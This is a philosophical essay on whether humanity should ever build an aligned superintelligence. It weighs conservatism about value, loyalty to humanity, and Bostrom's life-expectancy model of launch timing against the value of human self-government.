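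Bostrom and Ord think it would be a coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one. Cohen's argument doesn't depend on that coincidence, because he never claims that the present is best. He argues that whatever valuable thing happens to exist merits protection. Pugh and colleagues note that, on this view, if evolution had given people a very different nature, that nature would have merited protection instead.

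### Nebel on rational bias

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its old formula with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings, and customers protested. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, starts from this case and asks whether preferring the old formula because it was the status quo has to be irrational. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as irrational, but Nebel uses the term for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, and he leaves open whether the tendency is a mistake. He therefore reads the reversal test as a fallible test for *irrational* bias. A person passes it by giving a good reason for her preference, even if she would not have had that preference if things had been different.

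What counts as a good reason depends on one's theory of preference. Subjective theories hold that our reasons to prefer something come only from what we already want, while objective theories hold that they come from features of the things themselves. Many economists rely on subjective theories and also call status quo bias irrational, but Nebel argues that they can't plausibly do both.

People show status quo bias even where they seem to know as much about the alternatives as about what they have, which casts doubt on the idea that a fully informed person wouldn't have it. Economists could add "ignore what the status quo is" to the rules for an ideal chooser, but that would assume what they need to show, that the bias is irrational.

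They might say instead that the preference is arbitrary. Nebel imagines a genie who offers the British parliament the chance to switch to driving on the right at no cost, with every road sign reversed and every driver waking up with vivid memories of having driven that way. Many people would see no reason to stay on the left. Nebel explains this by saying that driving on the left isn't worth preserving for its own sake. A subjectivist can't give that explanation, because it relies on the idea that something can be worth preserving whether or not anyone wants it.

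On an objective theory, some things may be worth preserving even when something better could replace them, and Cohen's principle then makes some status quo bias rational. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to wish the first children had lived, however good the new ones are.

Nebel applies the principle to intelligence. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering it can say that either change would damage something valuable that exists now, perhaps our ways of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue because the reasons for raising intelligence may still be stronger.

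Cohen thought the reversal test did not apply to his view, since Bostrom and Ord discuss only the value of consequences. Nebel disagrees. Suppose two strangers are drowning, and a man can save them only by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. Nebel thinks the wrongness of taking it could make the outcome worse overall, even though fewer people would die. In the same way, rightly preserving something valuable can make an outcome better. The humanist needs this claim because her third premise compares whole worlds. If the duty to preserve things were only a rule about how to act, building a superintelligence might be wrong without making the resulting world any worse.

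The essay *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle is status quo bias turned into a theory. The objection has some force. People asked to imagine an inheritance from a great-uncle prefer whatever investment he happened to leave them, though they have no reason to cherish a treasury bill. This bias would probably make Cohen's principle attractive even if it were false, so its intuitive appeal is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. But most people would be a little embarrassed to notice that they had favoured the treasury bills for no reason, and few of them would think Job was making the same mistake.

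### Existence, history and attachment

Pugh and colleagues doubt that mere existence explains much of the case for keeping things in Cohen's examples. Suppose Michelangelo has enough material left to carve *Eve* without touching *David*. As soon as he finishes, he thinks of something even better, but making it would require destroying *Eve*. *Eve* exists and is beautiful, but the case for keeping it seems much weaker than the case for keeping *David*, which people have admired for centuries. Pugh and colleagues suggest that a shared history explains the difference.

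If so, someone who wants to maximise value may not need Cohen's bias. According to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), such a person can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as one more kind of value. This partly helps the humanist, because people have always run their own affairs, and if age adds value, human self-government should have a lot of it. But the humanist must then weigh that value against other goods, such as vaccines, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

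Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that people have a reason to preserve what they are attached to, because it hurts to lose what has become part of one's life. On this account too, people alive today have a reason to keep running things themselves. Their great-grandchildren might not, because if they grew up beside a superintelligence, they would be attached to that arrangement and it would hurt them to lose it.

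### Did our ancestors know better?

Political conservatives usually defend the status quo differently. They think existing arrangements contain the accumulated wisdom of many generations, so anyone who replaces them will probably do worse. A follower of Edmund Burke therefore doubts, on the evidence, that the replacement is better, whereas Cohen would keep a valuable thing even if he knew its replacement was better.

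Roache and Savulescu (2016) say in *Enhancing Conservatism* that the Burkean argument underlies much of the opposition to enhancement, especially that of Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics when it produced *Beyond Therapy*. They agree that caution is sensible and that many revolutions have backfired. But they expect enhancement to arrive in small steps, and they think Kass is open to the charge of status quo bias because he seems to object even to gradual change.

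They also doubt that established wisdom supports him, because our ancestors disagreed with one another and put much effort into trying to improve themselves. They don't think he can rely on a feeling that enhancement is wrong either, since such feelings change. Raymond Vande Wiele objected to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) so strongly that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it, but a decade later he was co-director of an IVF clinic.

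Finally, they imagine an enhancement that would make people wiser, humbler and more grateful for what they haven't chosen, the qualities that Kass and Sandel fear losing. A critic who rejected even this would have to explain what else he was protecting. *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* describes a similar challenge from other writers. Political conservatives tend to regard people as selfish, impulsive and bad at making decisions, and to doubt that education will cure these faults, so these writers think such conservatives should welcome at least some enhancements.

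Some of these replies are weaker against the humanist. A superintelligence would probably be a more sudden change than a memory pill, so Burke's warning about revolutions applies better to it. On the other hand, our ancestors never dealt with a machine that could out-think them, so their customs are not based on any experience of one. A conservative who distrusts human judgment also has to explain why he would turn down reliable help with it.

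### What exactly would she be keeping?

A humanist who accepts Cohen's principle still has to identify the valuable thing that superintelligence threatens. "A world in which humans are the most capable agents" may not be such a thing, because it describes a rank. When the Chrysler Building overtook the Eiffel Tower as the world's tallest structure in 1930, the Eiffel Tower lost its rank but was otherwise unchanged.

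She would do better to name the practices that depend on people being in charge. Nebel counts practices, traditions and institutions among the things conservatism about value can protect. Self-government is a good candidate, and so is science as something people do together, with its long apprenticeships and arguments. These are clearly more like *David* than like driving on the left.

A supporter of superintelligence can reply that it would be an addition, since nobody has to close a parliament or a laboratory to build one. But additions can do damage too. Pugh and colleagues imagine a glass tower, beautiful in itself, in the middle of the main quad at All Souls. A conservative would have good reason to be upset even though no old building has to come down for it.

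Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it respects the value of what is already there, which they explain mainly as continuity of form and function. The speed of a change doesn't settle whether it is organic. The glass tower would spoil the quad even if builders took fifty years to put it up, while electricians could wire the whole college in a week without harming it. They admit that the idea is vague and leaves many borderline cases.

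It still helps with superintelligence. If members of parliament went on debating flood defences and their votes decided what happened, a machine that did the engineering would be like the electricity. If they went on debating but no longer decided anything, parliament would have kept its form but lost its function, much like the college chapel turned into a gym. So the humanist can't use conservatism about value to avoid the question of whether people would lose their agency. Unless her second premise is true, there is no loss for her to object to on that principle.

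A further difficulty, which Pugh and colleagues raise about enhancement, is that some changes conserve things. They imagine a man called Edward, whose father has died at 72 with many regrets. Edward takes a drug that will stop him from ageing and give him thirty more years, so it preserves his memory, his hearing and himself. People are the clearest example of something irreplaceable. If an aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases of old age, a follower of Cohen would have a strong reason to build it, because refusing would mean losing particular people it could have saved.

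The humanist could correctly answer that human life has always included the death of each generation, and that a world without it would be different. But she would then be giving up individuals to preserve the pattern they belong to, and Cohen's principle gives her no obvious reason to value the pattern more than the individuals.

### How much may conservatism cost?

Bader gives the principle a simple form. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* gets for being an existing valuable thing. We should replace it only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ(*x*). Suppose the human-led world is worth 50 and gets an extra 15. We should then refuse a superintelligent world worth 60, although it is better, and accept one worth 80.

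Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste", because anyone who has it will sometimes turn down a better thing to keep a good one. He didn't say how much value they should give up this way. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes him asking readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others that may conflict with it.

To conclude that we should never build superintelligence, the humanist would need Δ(*x*) to be larger than any benefit that superintelligence could bring. Cohen rejected that, because he thought a large enough gain could make it right to replace a valuable thing, provided that we lament the loss. He also held that justice always comes before the conservative bias. Pugh and colleagues combine this with his belief that nobody should be worse off through sheer bad luck to derive an argument for some genetic enhancement, since nobody chooses their genes.

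The same reasoning could favour superintelligence. Cohen would call it unjust for a child to die of a curable disease because she was born in a poor country, and an aligned system might well end such deaths. The humanist could reply that living under a kind master is unjust too. That may be right, but it is Sparrow's argument, and if it succeeds, the humanist doesn't need Cohen's.

Conservatism gives the humanist a more lasting objection than an estimate of risk, which can change. A reason to preserve something valuable lasts as long as the thing does, so people in 2150 would still have that reason if they still ran their own affairs, though it would carry only limited weight.

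It would also change sides if anyone built the machine. Bader points out that the replacement is itself an existing thing once it has arrived, and so deserves extra weight of its own. With the figures above, and the same bonus of 15 for either world, the sums come out like this:

| World that already exists | Human-led world | World with superintelligence | What conservatism favours |
|---|---|---|---|
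| Human-led | 50 + 15 = 65 | 60 | Not building it |
| With superintelligence | 50 | 60 + 15 = 75 | Not removing it |

Bader considers this a defect in Cohen's theory, because under it we would dread a change beforehand but have no reason to regret it afterwards. Nebel is less troubled, since he thinks preferences can rationally depend on where one starts, and nobody here holds two contradictory preferences at the same time.

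If Nebel is right, people who refuse to build a superintelligence and people who refuse to switch off one they already have could both be rational, even with the same information. That protects the humanist from the charge of bias, but it also means she couldn't tell the second group that keeping theirs was a mistake.

She might say that their attachment doesn't count because they have grown used to something bad. Nebel discusses the similar case of a dominated housewife who has come to prefer her situation. He thinks her preference is irrational because of what domination is like, and conservatism about value was never meant to protect harm or injustice. But a supporter of superintelligence can make the same argument about attachment to the present world, which contains wars and famines as well as parliaments. Cohen's example of such a mixture was ancient Egypt, which had both the pyramids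 and slavery. Nebel believes that harm and injustice usually matter more than preserving what is valuable, and he warns that people who accept Cohen's principle will be tempted to use it as a rationalisation.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Some people would side with humanity without asking how valuable it is. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this attitude in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He didn't think human beings were important to the universe, because he didn't think the universe had a point of view. In one of his examples, benevolent and fair-minded aliens conclude that things would go better without us. Williams thought a person could take the human side without first proving the aliens wrong.

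Pugh and colleagues report that he worried about our "*ethical* identity as a species". On their reading, wanting to enhance humanity may express a kind of hatred for it as it is. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh and Kahane 2016) examines a related argument, that we have reason to resist radical changes to human nature because it is *ours*, whether or not it has any value in itself. Similarly, a mother's preference for her son over the boy next door doesn't rest on a comparison of the two.

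Pugh and colleagues answer that improving something is different from replacing it. An adulterer who finds somebody more charming is disloyal to his wife, while a wife who helps her husband overcome pathological envy so that their marriage will last is not. This is a good defence of enhancement, but a company that builds a superintelligence is making something else rather than improving anybody. If people then hand their common future over to it, the comparison with the adulterer is not so far-fetched.

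However, Williams's aliens want to get rid of us, and an aligned superintelligence would not. Loyalty is a guide to whose side to take when interests conflict, and an aligned superintelligence would have no interests that conflict with ours. A researcher who builds one to cure dementia could fairly claim to be on the human side. To object on grounds of loyalty, the humanist has to be loyal to humanity's position in the world as well as to human beings, and loyalty to a position is much harder to admire.

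Loyalty to one's own kind has also led to injustice. In the segregated American South, white juries acquitted white men who had killed black people, and many of the jurors would have said they were standing by their own. If "he is one of us" did not excuse those acquittals, it is fair to ask why "we are human" should be a better excuse. Defenders of Williams can reply that loyalty is acceptable within limits. A father may pay for his own daughter's piano lessons and nobody else's, but he may not bribe her examiner. The jurors denied other people the justice they were owed, whereas refusing to build a machine takes nothing from it.

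That reply deals with outsiders, but appeals to loyalty have often hurt insiders too, as when countries at war treat anyone with doubts as a traitor. If a woman wants a superintelligence because it might save her son, a humanist who calls her disloyal to humanity ought to explain why her son doesn't count as part of it.

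## What would it cost never to build superintelligence?

The woman who hopes a superintelligence might save her son points to one loss from never building it, and many people would share that loss. A humanist could try to reduce the loss by adopting a person-affecting view, on which the only people who matter are those who exist now or will exist whether or not we build it. Much of what enthusiasts promise, such as billions of happy descendants, then doesn't count, because nobody is worse off for never having been born.

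Bostrom and Ord discuss this view as an objection to enhancement. If we have no general reason to create cleverer people, we may also have no reason to turn ourselves into very different people, even if their lives would be better than ours.

Bostrom and Ord reply with another reversal. Hardly anyone thinks parents should deliberately choose embryos with a disorder that causes severe intellectual disability. A person-affecting critic can explain this by saying that the choice would be bad for people who already exist. But cleverer children should then be good for them, since those children might invent more cures and produce more resources for looking after the old. The critic's defence is even weaker when adults take the treatment themselves, because they already exist and get the benefit. The objection is serious only for a very large enhancement, which might replace a person with somebody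 else. In that case, Bostrom and Ord return to their comparison with children growing up.

This defence helps an opponent of superintelligence even less. A superintelligence need not turn anyone into a different person, and many of the people it might cure are alive now. A humanist who holds a person-affecting view must therefore count the losses of these people, who would lose most from a ban.

### How many years would people give up?

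Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks a superintelligence could find cures for all diseases and restore the old to youthful health. On his account, if superintelligence is never built, people will die whom it could have saved.

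The number of people who die each day is somewhat higher than the number superintelligence would save, even on Bostrom's own assumptions. He supposes that superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. Roughly 16,000 of the world's eight billion people would still die each day, mostly from external causes such as accidents. The other 150,000 or so would survive only once the treatments had reached everybody.

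His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Let P be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence and L₁ the number they would have with it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching raises people's quality-adjusted life expectancy if

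(1 − P) × q₁ × L₁ > q₀ × L₀.

Bostrom writes this with yearly death rates, but when the rate is constant, life expectancy equals one divided by the rate. He sets L₀ at 40, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. A constant death rate of 0.07% gives an L₁ of about 1,400. He also tries an L₁ of 60, in case the underlying processes of ageing prove untreatable. The table gives the highest risk of annihilation at which launching still breaks even.

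| Years left with superintelligence | Quality unchanged | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Few people would act on the 97% figure. At a 96% risk of death, launching gives a 4% chance of 1,400 more years, which averages 56 years, more than the 40 expected without it. But someone with 40 good years ahead would have to accept almost certain death to take that chance. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and he goes on to model people who value each additional year less than the one before.

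He also considers people who care less about a year of life merely because it comes later. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years count as about 18 and 1,400 count as about 33, so the break-even risk in the simple model falls from 97% to 44%. His fuller calculations give a similar result. If safety research makes no progress, people who discount at 3% should launch at a risk of 20% but never at 50%.

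In Bostrom's model, waiting can be worthwhile when safety research makes progress. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year and people don't discount the future, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years when it starts at 50%. But a humanist has assumed that the system is aligned, so for her the risk is already zero, and the model gives no other reason to delay.

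### Putting the humanist loss into the formula

Bostrom's table covers only cases in which life with superintelligence is at least as good, year for year, as life now. The humanist thinks it would be worse. Bostrom does not apply his formula to her objection, but she can do so by setting P at zero and letting q₁ fall below q₀. Refusal then gives people more quality-adjusted life only if

q₁ / q₀ < L₀ / L₁.

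If people would live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, never building it would be better for them only if a year with superintelligence were worth less than about 3% of a year now, or roughly ten days. If they would live only 60 more years with it, a year with superintelligence would have to be worth less than 67% of a year now, or eight months.

The first condition is very hard to believe. People under dictatorships have little say in their common future, and some risk their lives to get more, but hardly anyone would say that a year under a dictatorship is worth only ten days in a democracy. A person living alongside an aligned superintelligence might also keep considerable control over her own life. And because q₁ covers everything about that life, including good health and freedom from poverty, the loss of agency must outweigh those gains to lower q₁ at all.

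The second condition is easier to take seriously. Some people with 60 years ahead of them would give up 20 to live in a world that people still ran, and the formula doesn't show that they would be wrong.

Health researchers ask questions of this kind to measure how much a year in poor health is worth to the person living it. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People making decisions for the patients expected them to give up more. Surviving patients who were asked again a year later would give up even less. The study concerned health, and someone might mind losing agency far more than losing mobility. But the results should caution anyone who puts a very low value on a life they have never lived, including a humanist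 judging life beside a superintelligence.

The model also requires both quality weights to be positive. If life beside a superintelligence were worse than no life at all, living longer would make things worse, and refusing to build one would clearly be better. But a humanist who said this would have to tell people they would be better off dead than living under a kind master.

Discounting helps her much more:

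| Years left with superintelligence | Refusal wins, without discounting, if a year then is worth less than | Refusal wins, with 3% discounting, if a year then is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3% of a year now | 56% of a year now |
| 60 | 67% of a year now | 85% of a year now |

However, discounting the future is awkward for a humanist, because she worries most about a lasting loss of freedom. At 3% a year, a loss of freedom a century from now counts only about a twentieth as much as the same loss today.

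### Is seventy years enough?

A humanist might say instead that most of those 1,400 years are worth very little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond seventy does not make someone much better off, just as a cup holds no more once it is full. If this is right, superintelligence is much less appealing, although it could still improve people's lives and help more of them reach seventy.

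Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the pain, loneliness and failing abilities that now come with it. These limit the appeal of extra years, but they don't show what those years would be worth to someone in full health whose friends were still alive.

The reversal test is useful here too, since seventy is suspiciously close to how long people already live. Bostrom and Ord suggest asking whether people should slow their ageing if an environmental hazard were about to shorten their healthy lives. If they should, and the hazard later disappeared, they would live longer than before, and it would be strange for them to take up heavy smoking to prevent that. Someone who thinks that years after seventy add nothing to a life can agree that nobody should smoke, because she thinks the extra years are harmless. But she still has to explain why lives stop getting better at about their current length.

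Never building superintelligence would also hurt some people more than others. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait for one. A healthy 30-year-old professor who opposes superintelligence might hope to live another fifty years without it, and she may have a satisfying job and some influence over public affairs. A 70-year-old farm labourer with a failing heart has much less to lose. Bostrom says measures of social welfare in the public policy literature often give extra weight to the worst off. If we do the same, the labourer's interests should count for more than the professor's.

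### Can a humanist reject the sum?

She can object that the formula measures the wrong thing. It adds up how well each person's life goes, but humanity's control over its own future may matter beyond its effect on individual lives. Imagine that a large, well-run empire offers to annex a small republic, whose citizens would live five years longer as a result. Many of them would vote against it. They might value those five years as highly as anyone else does and still refuse to trade their independence for them. Conservatism about value supports this attitude, and so does the belief that nobody may take away a people's self-government for their own good.

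This is a respectable position, but the example leaves out two difficulties. Citizens who wanted the extra years could usually move to the empire, whereas a worldwide ban on superintelligence would leave a dying patient with nowhere to go. The citizens might also vote yes, but a humanist who says "never" has to oppose superintelligence even if nearly everyone wants it after long reflection. That seems inconsistent with defending people's right to shape their common future.

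She might also say that the labourer is killed by heart disease, not by people who decline to build a machine, and that nobody owes him an invention that does not exist. That is a fair description of an engineer who chooses a different career, but it is less convincing for a government that threatens to imprison engineers who would build the machine, because that government is actively preventing a rescue. Even so, many people think preventing a rescue can be justified when the rescue would wrong somebody else, as it would if doctors could save five patients only by killing a sixth.

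Even if a humanist rejects the sum, she must still weigh agency against lives, unless she thinks agency always comes first. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, and most of its people accepted this because they were fighting for survival. They expected to get their elections back, so the case differs from permanent subordination. But it suggests that most people think political control can be traded for lives at some rate. A humanist who rejects Bostrom's rate should propose another.

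### Medicine without superintelligence

The humanist's best reply may be to question L₀. Bostrom's figure of 40 years holds only if medicine stays much as it is, but people who gave up superintelligence could still build narrower tools, such as systems that design drugs or read scans. If those tools doubled the years people had left, to 80, refusal would be better if a year with superintelligence was worth less than about 6% of a year without it. If the tools gave people 700 years, the threshold would be 50%. If they gave people all 1,400, refusal would be better if superintelligence caused any net loss in the quality of life.

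Bostrom allows that a breakthrough against ageing could come from less advanced AI, from specialised uses of AGI that stop short of full deployment, or from ordinary medical research. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching, because most of them would still be alive at the end of the wait. In one of his scenarios, where the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years at present death rates, 6.3 years if death rates fall to the level he expects from superintelligence, and almost 15 years if people also discount the future less.

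He adds that even if people stopped dying, launching could still eventually be the best choice, provided that superintelligence improved life enough. The humanist denies that it would. Once narrow tools have ended death, the argument from lost years no longer applies, and the remaining disagreement is about whether life beside a superintelligence would be better.

But she can't count on having those tools. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Treatments from a superintelligence would face the same delays, unless it could predict their effects so well that people agreed to skip the trials. He finds a breakthrough before AGI more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

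It is also unclear how narrow the tools could stay. Ageing affects nearly every part of the body, and a system that cured it would probably have to plan experiments, interpret the results and revise its theories for years. A humanist who would accept such a system because it did nothing outside biology has a workable alternative to superintelligence, unless the work needs most of a superintelligence's abilities. In that case, she would have to choose between the cure and the ban.

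Narrow tools could also make the world more dangerous. Bostrom mentions specialised AI that helps people make new biological weapons or run swarms of autonomous drones, and he thinks more advanced AI could have defended people against some of these dangers. A ban that allowed these tools but not more advanced AI might therefore shorten L₀. But some of the same tools could help with defence, for example by detecting a new virus early, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

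### What if the benefits never arrive?

Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could give people 1,400 years of life. For the sake of the model, Bostrom assumes treatments that keep everyone's risk of death as low as a 20-year-old's. Even a superintelligence might find the human body harder to repair than he expects.

This doubt is reasonable, but it does little to help the humanist unless it is very strong. If the treatments have only a 10% chance of working, and people otherwise live no longer than they would have anyway, the average is 176 years. Refusing to build superintelligence is then better only if a year beside a superintelligence is worth less than 23% of a year now. If the chance is 1%, the average is about 54 years and the threshold rises to 75%. Someone who distrusts arguments based on small chances of enormous benefits will give little weight to the second calculation, but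 the first is harder to dismiss.

Other promised benefits depend on people acting on an answer as well as on finding it. A cheap and effective measles vaccine has existed since the 1960s, yet measles still kills tens of thousands of people a year, mainly because many children don't get vaccinated. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help people coordinate, for instance by advising them on how to avoid wars. People might ignore its advice, as they often ignore good advice now. A superintelligence that could reliably get them to cooperate would bring larger benefits, but it would also have more influence over their decisions, which is what the humanist fears.

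Her doubts about the system's powers can weaken her own objection, because a machine that couldn't cure ageing or settle conflicts might also be too weak to take over running the world. She can answer that a system might be excellent at governing people but poor at curing them. But a superintelligence by definition greatly exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, so she can't assume that it would be good only at the things she dislikes.

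### People who have not been born

Bostrom's models count only people alive today, and he leaves later generations for future work. Counting later generations usually favours more caution when the danger is extinction. He notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays could be best, if they made extinction less likely, from an impersonal point of view, which also counts people who might never exist.

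The humanist assumes that the system is safe, so that argument for delay does not apply. But counting later generations helps her in a different way. Suppose the population stays at eight billion with or without superintelligence. Over a thousand years, people then live a total of eight trillion years in either case, divided among fewer, longer lives if superintelligence is built. The advantage of 1,400 years over 40 no longer affects the sum, so refusal comes out better whenever q₁ is even slightly lower than q₀.

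Some people will find this way of counting chilling, because it treats a person who dies as fully replaced by one who is born. Bereavement and the fear of death still count to some extent, because they would lower q₀. A supporter of superintelligence can also reply that an aligned system might prevent extinction from some other cause, or let many more people live well. Either would add years that a comparison of equal populations leaves out.

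The humanist still can't switch between views to suit her argument. On a person-affecting view, she may ignore the happy descendants whom superintelligence might make possible, but she must also ignore most of the descendants who would live under a superintelligent master, since different people would be born if nobody built superintelligence. If she objects on their behalf, she must also count the benefits they would receive.

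### Could people change their minds?

Refusal seems to have the clear advantage that people could reverse it. If they regretted it in 2100, they could build a superintelligence then, whereas they might be stuck with one they built now. An aligned system would step aside if people wanted that on reflection, but by then they might no longer know how to manage without it. When two options look about equally good, it is sensible to choose the one that leaves the other open.

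This is a good argument for waiting but a strange one for "never", because its reassurance is that people can still build superintelligence later, and the humanist hopes they won't. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty with no end date, seem to favour building it eventually, perhaps after genetically engineered geniuses have worked out how to do so safely.

Humanity could reconsider a ban after fifty years, but at the present rate, about three billion people would have died by then.

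A ban might also be harder to lift than it looks. Bostrom warns that a pause people accepted as brief could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Germany's government announced a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It soon decided to abandon nuclear power altogether, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. But pauses sometimes end. Scientists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within a few years.

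Bostrom thinks how long a pause lasts depends largely on who imposes it. If the leading company slows down to do more safety work, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government's moratorium can last longer, especially if a popular campaign has made superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because no one could continue the work elsewhere. Someone who wants a pause for safety's sake should worry about that permanence. A humanist would welcome it, but she couldn't then defend the ban by saying that people were free to change their minds.

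The humanist also has to consider how governments would enforce a ban for centuries. Training the most capable systems now takes large data centres, which inspectors can find. If computers keep getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient, a small group might one day be able to do the same work in an ordinary building. Enforcement would then need increasingly intrusive inspection, and Bostrom lists a shift towards totalitarian government among the ways a pause could backfire. Restricting the manufacture of advanced chips might avoid some of this for a long time. If it didn't, people would have to live with inspectors they couldn't refuse, and the humanist would have to count that as a loss of agency too.
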